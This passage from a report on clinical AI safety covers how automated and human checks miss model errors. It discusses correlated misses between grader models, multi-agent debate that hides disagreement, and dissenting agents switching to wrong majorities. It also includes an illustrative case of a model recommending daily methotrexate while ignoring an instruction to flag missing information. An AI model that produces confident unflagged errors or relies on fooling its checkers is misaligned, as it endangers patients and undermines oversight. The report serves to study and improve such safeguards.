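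|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are correct, or about 30%. The check is still somewhat useful, because errors make up 1.2% of the answers that pass, compared with 5% of all answers. But a clinician who investigates every alarm will usually find nothing wrong, and may start to dismiss the alarms.

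In general, if p is the share of faulty answers, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of alarms that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

A test set made of matched pairs has p = 0.5. The same check would then raise 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones per 1,000 answers, so 89% of its alarms would be correct. This share is higher only because more of the answers contain errors. The share of correct alarms in a planted-error test, such as CuraView's 76.5%, is therefore a poor guide to the share in a hospital where errors are rarer.

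The search-based check does much worse. With a sensitivity of 78% and false alarms on 55% of sound answers, it would raise 39 correct alarms and about 525 false ones, so only 7% of its alarms would be correct. That 7% is too low if many of the flagged originals were in fact wrong. It may be too high because the 55% covers only the passage that the researchers later altered, and an average answer contained 32 claims.

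### Two checks that miss the same errors

Adding a second check seems an obvious way to catch the 10 errors that passed. If it also has a sensitivity of 80% and its misses are independent of the first check's, it catches 8 of the 10 and leaves 2. If it misses exactly the same errors, all 10 remain. For cases in between, let φ be the correlation between the two checks' misses. The number of errors that pass both checks is

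50 × (0.2² + φ × 0.2 × 0.8) = 2 + 8φ.

Six errors remain if the correlation is 0.5. A second check also adds work, because it flags about 86 additional sound answers if its specificity is 90% and its false alarms are independent.

Using models from different companies does not guarantee that their misses are independent. Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 grade the same 2,039 pairs from HealthBench, each pairing an original with a faulty version. The three models scored the original higher in 31%, 40% and 41% of pairs. A majority vote did so in 34%, a lower share than two of the three models reached alone. The vote removed some noise, as the faulty version scored higher in only 6% of pairs. But all three judges used the same rubric, and if no criterion covers a changed dose, the rubric gives them little basis for lowering the score.

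Agreement between models can also hide incompatible reasoning. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which three agents, separately prompted copies of a language model, all correctly recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat that is causing symptoms. One correctly explains that atropine blocks muscarinic receptors, but another wrongly says that it stimulates beta-1 receptors, and the third wrongly says that it inhibits the enzyme acetylcholinesterase.

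The three agents' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement reached through three sound arguments, because at least two of their arguments cannot be the reason the answer is right. Plausibly, all three learned the same association between a slow heartbeat and atropine, and each then produced a justification for it. That association happens to be correct, but models that share a wrong one will tend to make the same mistake, whether they are answering or checking.

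Wang and Yang measured how well the agents' reasoning matched. Their program splits each explanation into steps and pairs each step with the closest one from another agent that gave the same answer. A pair scores −1 if the steps contradict each other. Otherwise, it is scored on how similar the steps are in meaning.

On 499 questions from MedThink-Bench, a set with expert explanations, one round of debate between agents reduced contradictory pairs from 14.4% to 5.4%. But it also lowered the average similarity from 0.801 to 0.769, and the agents' explanations covered fewer of the points that experts considered important. Wang and Yang conclude that the agents dropped steps that others disputed without adopting shared reasons.

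The evidence for this "illusion" is uneven. On MedQA, debate barely changed the overall alignment score. The fall in contradictions also partly reflects selection, because the measure leaves out questions on which no two agents agree. On MedThink-Bench, such questions rose from 5.6% of the total before debate to 14.2% after. If all of them counted as contradictory, debate would no longer appear to reduce contradictions.

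The agents' explanations became much more alike, with similarity rising to 0.914, when a stricter format required each agent to name a medical fact behind every claim and say whether it agreed with specific claims by the others. Accuracy did not improve. With the main model, it was 2.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents can therefore agree on both an answer and the reasons for it and still be wrong.

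Nguyen Van, Kieu Thi Thu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, measured how discussion affects the use of agreement between agents to detect wrong answers. Three agents answered a medical question separately, read a summary of all three analyses and voted again. Agreement in the first votes was somewhat useful for detecting wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.69 depending on the model and the question set. After the consultation, the AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance.

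The second vote hides earlier disagreement among the agents. On MedQA, unanimous final answers were correct 81% to 94% of the time if the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58% to 63% if they had begun with a 2–1 split. When only the dissenter was correct, it switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases. Correct answers were still lost this way in a test with three different models. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes the same pressure on correct minorities, as well as systems that combined the agents' conclusions without detecting that they had placed the same disease in different parts of the body.

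Nguyen Van and colleagues recommend using the votes cast before the consultation to decide which answers a clinician should review. Similarly, separate checks on the soft path should each record a verdict before receiving the others' results. This prevents one check's verdict from influencing another's, but it does not remove a wrong assumption that all the checks shared from the start.

### Clinicians as the check

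Most designs for clinical AI leave the final check to a clinician, who has knowledge the model lacks and can examine the patient. Researchers have also tested this safeguard with planted errors and found it weaker than these advantages suggest. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

The effect predates language models. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3%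 to 45.5%.

In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

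Physicians with the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty set scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. The share of cases with the right leading diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the losses on those cases were about twice as large, or 28 points for the adjusted score. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

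The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap could come from losing correct help on three cases rather than from being misled by wrong advice. Another experiment suggests that wrong advice can itself do harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below the level without AI.

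Reviewing a finished text may be harder still, because the reader has no diagnosis of their own to compare it with. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty replies, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and one of the 20 corrected all four.

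Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the planted errors: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. None of these is obscure, yet at least 65% of the physicians missed each one, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty draft without any edits. So for every error, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the draft but left the mistake in, which means a hospital can't rely on edits as evidence of careful review.

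After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, reviewers could be more likely to miss each remaining error when a model is more reliable.

A reviewer who misses two thirds of errors adds much less than an independent check with a sensitivity of 80%. In the illustrative example, 10 errors passed the automated check. The reviewer would leave about 7 of them, even if the reviewer's misses were independent of the software's.

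### An intervention that helped

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six cases to 72 physicians with AI training, along with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families.

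The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the cues only together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The traffic light is the more interesting cue for the soft path because a busy clinician can use it to decide where to look.

However, planted errors favor this kind of cue. The researchers inserted the mistakes on purpose, so there is little reason to expect the three rating models to share them, and the models would probably give such advice a low rating. If ChatGPT made a natural error that the other models also tend to make, the light could be green, and the clinician would have a new reason to trust the wrong answer. The trial would have to be repeated with natural errors to find out how often this happens.

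Explanations are a less promising remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the reasons for a recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. The atropine example shows that a model can easily state a false reason with confidence.

### What planted errors cannot show

Planted errors can be easier to detect than natural ones because the planting leaves traces. Farrow and colleagues found such a trace in MedHallu, a benchmark of medical hallucinations. About half of its correct answers refer directly to the study they came from, but fewer than 15% of the false answers do. A detector could do well by looking for these references, without judging any medical facts. The researchers discarded 510 of the 1,000 answer pairs for this reason.

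Planted errors can also be harder to catch than natural ones. The editing rules in *When Rubrics Fail* allowed a dosage error to change only a few words of an otherwise good answer, whereas a model that gives a wrong dose because it has misunderstood the case may make other mistakes nearby that alert the reader. Detection also depends on the surrounding text. With the same model inserting the errors, the HealthBench score fell in 31% of the pairs based on o3's answers, but in 47% of those based on answers from the much weaker OpenBioLLM-70B. Part of this difference is because o3's answers are longer.

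Omissions are especially hard to plant. An editor can only delete something that the original answer contained, but a model's natural omission is often something that never came up in its reasoning. The search-based check had to exclude omissions because there is no claim to look up.

The same problem affects the error closest to imputation, failing to ask for missing information. The editing rules allowed the researchers to plant this error only by removing text, so the original answer had to ask for something first. Across the three benchmarks, it makes up 84 of 6,344 pairs, including 6 on HealthBench. It may be much more common in practice. In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock reports that a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real conversations between patients and doctors found that AI drafts often skipped follow-up questions.

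In tests on people, the number of planted errors can also change how carefully participants read. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts in the study by Biro and colleagues, and in half of the faulty set of recommendations in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues. A doctor who sees one error in a hundred answers may be less watchful than these participants. But a doctor with a real patient has more reason to be careful than one reading fictitious messages.

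Older evidence shows that clinicians miss natural errors as well as planted ones. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. A quarter is well below the two thirds in the study of draft messages, but the tasks differ too much to conclude that natural errors are easier to catch.

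*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a randomised trial in real clinics. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, and they take this as evidence against direct copying of its assessments. But because the comparison measures broad differences across many notes, it could easily miss a few cases in which a physician accepted a serious error.

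For the soft path, researchers could avoid some of these problems by removing facts from the patient's record, as in ClinDet-Bench, instead of altering the answer, so that the model makes the error in its own words. They could then mix the models' wrong answers with a realistic number of sound ones, give them to the automated checks and to clinicians, and measure how many natural imputations each misses.

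## Observations of systems in use, incident reviews and clinician surveys

Planting errors measures what a check misses, but not how often a language model gives bad advice in routine use. Some of the best evidence on routine use comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi that has used a language model to comment on its clinicians' work since 2024.

Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic record. Each time the officer finishes a field, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, but the officer still makes every decision. Green means no concerns, yellow is advice the officer may open or ignore,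 and red is a pop-up the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

### Fewer errors in the notes, similar outcomes for patients

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied the tool in early 2025 (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Penda gave access to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

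Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 55% to 48%. History-taking errors fell the most in relative terms, by 32%.

The physicians rated only the clinicians' notes. A tool that leads clinicians to write fuller notes can improve these ratings without changing much for the patient. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

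Clinicians did not automatically act on the alerts. In the first month, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert was only slightly lower in the AI group than in the other group, where the software logged alerts but hid them. The AI group's share fell substantially after Penda introduced coaching and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patients' outcomes directly in a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

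Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group, whose officers had the tool, and 2.0% of those in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group.

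The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. As in the first study, the notes were better with the tool.

### Harmful advice

Three reviews have looked for harmful advice from AI Consult. The first two cover version 1, which commented only when a clinician asked it to, and the third covers the automatic version 2.

| Review | What the reviewers examined | Unsafe or harmful advice |
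|---|---|---|
| Penda's own quality team, version 1 | 99 cases they could rate | 0 |
| Physician panel, July to September 2024 | 1,469 records | 115 (7.8%) |
| Expert panel in the trial, version 2 | 1,000 red alerts | 42 (4.2%) |

The second review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues), covers a period when Penda was using version 1. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 random cases would be less than one in a thousand. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, so a harm rate means little unless readers know who judged the answers.

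The physician panel found hallucinations in 50 of the records (3.4%), mostly acronyms or drug names that the model had expanded wrongly. At least 65 of the 115 records with harmful advice, more than half, therefore contained no hallucination by the panel's definition, and a hospital that tracked only hallucinations would have missed them.

The panel also judged that the management advice agreed with local guidelines in all but 14 of the 1,469 records, so it must have judged the advice consistent with guidelines in at least 101 of the records with harmful advice. Misapplied guidance would produce this pattern, but so would other errors, such as adding an unnecessary test to otherwise standard care.

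In the trial, the expert panel rated 918 of the 1,000 red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and ignored it in the rest. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since most of the advice was sound, the usual mistake was probably to ignore good advice or follow only part of it. The planted-error trials found the opposite problem, automation bias. However, physicians in those trials could consult the AI while making a diagnosis, whereas AI Consult flags problems in what the clinician has already written.

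The 4.2% figure covers only red alerts, so cases where the model wrongly showed green could not enter the sample. On the soft path, imputation would tend to cause this kind of error, because a missing finding that the model fills in as normal does not trigger an alert.

Neither 2025 study found that the tool's advice had harmed a patient. Reviewers in the trial examined 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and linked none to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

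### How closely AI Consult resembles the soft path

Like the soft path, AI Consult uses a language model to reason over a patient's notes and guideline text, and no rule engine determines its answer. But the guideline text is a summary written into the prompt, and the studies don't describe any search for passages that fit the particular patient. The model also reviews every visit, including simple ones that a rule could have settled, and comments on a clinician's plan instead of producing its own. Its error rates could therefore be lower than those of a soft path that receives only the cases the rules can't settle.

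Before it used a language model, Penda built rule-based decision trees for some common conditions into the electronic record in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, the trees and other efforts to improve quality raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. The rules covered too few situations to help with most of what a clinician sees, so Penda turned to a language model. Korom and colleagues do not describe any system for passing cases from the decision trees to the model.

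They also report that early versions of the automatic tool raised red alerts for missing vital signs and for missing parts of the patient's history. Penda kept the vital-sign alerts but relaxed the history alerts, because acting on all of them would have required too drastic a change in how its clinicians write notes. It also stopped the tool from asking for tests that its clinics could not perform.

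This is the same trade-off between premature judgment and needless abstention as in ClinDet-Bench, but Penda settled it according to what its clinicians could tolerate. An item that clinicians rarely write down may still decide the case. For conclusions that depend on a score, a check like Vera Zúñiga's could reduce alerts without ignoring such items.

### What users tell a record-search tool to do

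*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied Scout, a tool Duke University Health System built to answer questions about one patient's record. Every claim in its answers has a citation that opens the source. Scout is not supposed to diagnose or recommend treatment, so it corresponds more to the retrieval half of the soft path than to the reasoning half.

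Over 11 months, 2,635 users gave Scout 80,465 tasks. In 15.6% of the tasks, users told the model to use only the record or other supplied evidence, or not to make unsupported inferences. One user wrote, "Do not hallucinate, do not extrapolate, do not make conclusions". In 15.1%, users told the model how to handle missing information, such as by leaving a field blank.

These percentages are approximate. GPT-5.6 Luna assigned the labels and a physician reviewed a sample, but the researchers did not estimate the labels' accuracy. The first category is also broad, since it includes a prompt that only limited the search to notes by certain kinds of clinician. Scout's own standing instructions may also have protected the remaining tasks. The figures still suggest that designers cannot rely on users to ask for abstention.

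Instructions for handling missing information can themselves create ambiguity. One user told Scout to enter "N/A" in any field it could not find, which a later reader could take to mean "not applicable". Another asked Scout for a one-line medical history that left out cancer and organ transplants if the patient had had neither. A line that does not mention cancer could mean either that the record rules it out or that Scout found nothing about it. The next clinician will probably assume the patient has never had cancer, and a language model that later retrieves the line may generate the same conclusion.

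In about 15% of tasks (11,794), users also asked for more than a search, requesting a calculation, score, risk assessment, recommendation or other judgment. One user asked for the patient's correct triage level based on the first vital signs, triage note, history and medications. If a vital sign is missing, that question raises the same problem as the invented patient's CHADS2 score. A tool designed only to find documents can therefore end up doing the soft path's work.

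The Duke team found two relevant defects during the rollout. In the first, the component that searches the record could fail after it had begun to return evidence. The software checked for evidence only once, when that component finished its turn, so Scout could in principle write an answer with no supporting evidence. The team moved the check to just before the final answer and added two automatic tests that run before each new release.

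Clinicians found the second defect while testing a prompt for discharge summaries. The model sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake. The team told the model to copy medication information word for word and not to calculate doses. Neither defect is known to have affected a patient's chart, and the second occurred only in testing.

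Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete series of incidents. A manual review of 187 claims in an earlier trial of Scout found no fabrications, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 1.6%.

### Reviewing one failure at a time

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they reconstruct a bad outcome without assigning blame and decide what to change. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose the same for clinical AI in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*. The person who reports a failure records the input, the output, what a safe output would have been and how somebody noticed the problem. Investigators may later add technical details, such as the model version and the logs. A panel then classifies the failure in four steps, by trigger, mechanism, effect on care and corrective action.

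The paper works through five cases, none of which happened to a patient. The researchers used one set of instructions to generate all the model outputs for illustration, although each form lists its source as "Clinician report".

In the first case, a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis sees a new doctor. Her old records list methotrexate 10 mg but not how often she takes it. She asks for a refill of 10 mg daily, the dose printed on her pill bottle. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis normally take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can be fatal. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended the daily refill, with routine monitoring and blood tests in six weeks.

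| Step | Classification of the methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Incomplete transferred records, and a bottle that says "daily" |
| Mechanism | The model accepted the bottle's label and missed a well-known danger |
| Effect on care | A recommendation that could cause severe harm if the doctor followed it |
| Corrective action | A fixed check on methotrexate frequency, verification of the medication history, pharmacist review of high-risk refills, and monitoring of similar cases |

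The instructions required the model to identify any missing information that its recommendation depended on and explain how that information would change the advice. The records did not include the dosing frequency, but the answer included no mention of this gap or of the conflict with normal practice. A check that compares the answer with the prompt would probably approve it, because the prompt contains the word "daily", whereas a rule that rejects daily methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis would block it.

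Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications (four for each of five cases). This is weak evidence that the method is reliable, because the reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's authors and the cases are short and clear. Real incidents often have missing logs and several plausible causes. The cases also provide no evidence of how often models fail, since the researchers chose them to illustrate failures.

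### Errors that became rules

A development log records failures more continuously than a set of examples does. The developers of an experimental medication-review system logged 31 problems in early 2026 while testing it on invented patients. In the system, one language model drafts a care plan for a pharmacist, a second looks for objections to it, and a third checks whether it follows regulations.

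One test patient was taking warfarin, which prevents clots but makes bleeding more likely, and had a history of falls and new neurological symptoms, so a doctor would have to consider a brain haemorrhage. The drafting model listed haemorrhage in some runs and omitted it in others, from the same patient data. Repeating the question could expose this error.

The developers responded with a fixed rule. If a patient takes an anticoagulant, has neurological symptoms and is at risk of falling, the system fails any run whose text doesn't contain "haemorrhage" or a related term. The rule reliably catches a complete omission, but it only checks for words, so a draft that wrongly ruled out a haemorrhage would pass.

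In the second case, after the developers improved the drafting model's evidence, it wrote such a polished plan for the same high-risk patient that the reviewing model agreed with it. The system therefore gave a green light, even though the patient was taking drugs with a narrow margin between a helpful and a harmful dose and some of the laboratory results were more than a month old. Disagreement between the models had been the only warning signal, and the better draft removed it. The developers added a rule that such a patient cannot receive a green light, whatever the reviewing model concludes.

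Both fixes moved part of the decision from the soft path towards the hard path. Many of the log's other fixes did the same, such as using ordinary code to calculate a patient's age after the model had produced 85 in one run and 86 in another. Such rules work well for errors people have already seen. At the time of the log, the detailed drug rule covered only warfarin and digoxin, so a patient taking another dangerous drug still depended on the reviewing model.

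Fixed rules also need maintenance. The developers accidentally deleted a check for a dangerous drug interaction while tidying the code. They also built the age calculation but did not connect it to the models that needed it until some time later. The log contains no safety failures after the fixes, but the final validation used only four invented patients, the same ones the developers had used to find the problems.

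### What clinicians remember

Surveys can reach clinicians in many hospitals at once, but they measure experience and opinion. Most respondents to the survey by Kim and colleagues, whose taxonomy appears at the start of this report, said they had encountered medical hallucinations. This is good evidence that clinicians meet such errors in practice, but it does not give an error rate, because a clinician who saw one hallucination in a thousand answers counts the same as one who sees a hallucination every day. Clinicians who had a bad experience may also be more likely to respond, and clinicians cannot report errors they did not notice.

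Clinicians' satisfaction with a tool is a poor substitute for measuring its benefit. Every clinician with AI Consult who answered Penda's survey said the tool had improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. The later trial found no clear difference in treatment failure. The tool may still have improved the clinicians' notes, or had benefits too small for the trial to detect, but their survey answers are not enough to establish either.

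Duke surveyed 100 Scout users in May 2026, before the tool became widely available. Respondents said it saved them 5 to 15 minutes of chart reading per patient, and some said it had found information they had missed. Many of these early users had probably sought out the tool, and the researchers did not link their answers to the logs. Any who had stopped reading the whole chart would find it hard to notice what Scout left out.

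### Why practice rarely gives a rate for the soft path

None of these sources reports a hallucination rate for cases in which a rule engine ran first and found no applicable rule. To calculate one, a hospital would need to know which answers the language model gave in those cases and which of those answers were wrong.

The first number matters because an overall hallucination rate can hide a much higher rate on one path. Suppose 3% of a hybrid system's answers contain a hallucination, all from the soft path. The soft path's own rate is then 5% if it produces 60% of the answers (0.03/0.6), but 30% if it produces only 10%. Adding rules would make this harder to see, because the overall rate could fall while the cases left for the model became more difficult.

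Even the investigators' form in Mui and colleagues has no field for whether the system tried any rules before the model answered. It covers the model version, the configuration, the completeness of the source data and the available logs. A hospital could easily add the missing field, since the software already determines whether a rule activated.

Unnoticed errors are a harder problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 soft-path answers contain a hallucination. If clinicians notice a third of them, as in the study of draft messages by Biro and colleagues, and report half of those, the incident log will contain about eight. The reported rate will be 0.8% when the true rate is 5%. If the hospital then trains staff to spot errors, the reported rate will rise even though the model has not changed.

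Reviewing a random sample of answers can find errors that nobody reported. Reviewers miss errors too, but if two of them check the same sample separately, they can estimate how many they missed. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same errors, which is likely when the model fills in a missing fact with something so plausible that neither reviewer thinks to look it up.

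Researchers can also run a model on past records, where its mistakes cannot affect patients' care. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (December 2025) used data from a database of more than two million adults in England to examine how an LLM-based medication review system failed at different levels of clinical complexity. Its authors believed it was the first evaluation of such a system on real NHS primary care data.

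For a soft path, an audit of this kind should also record why the rules returned nothing, because the remedy depends on the cause. If most of the errors began with a misread fact, for instance, a more cautious prompt for the final answer would prevent few of them.
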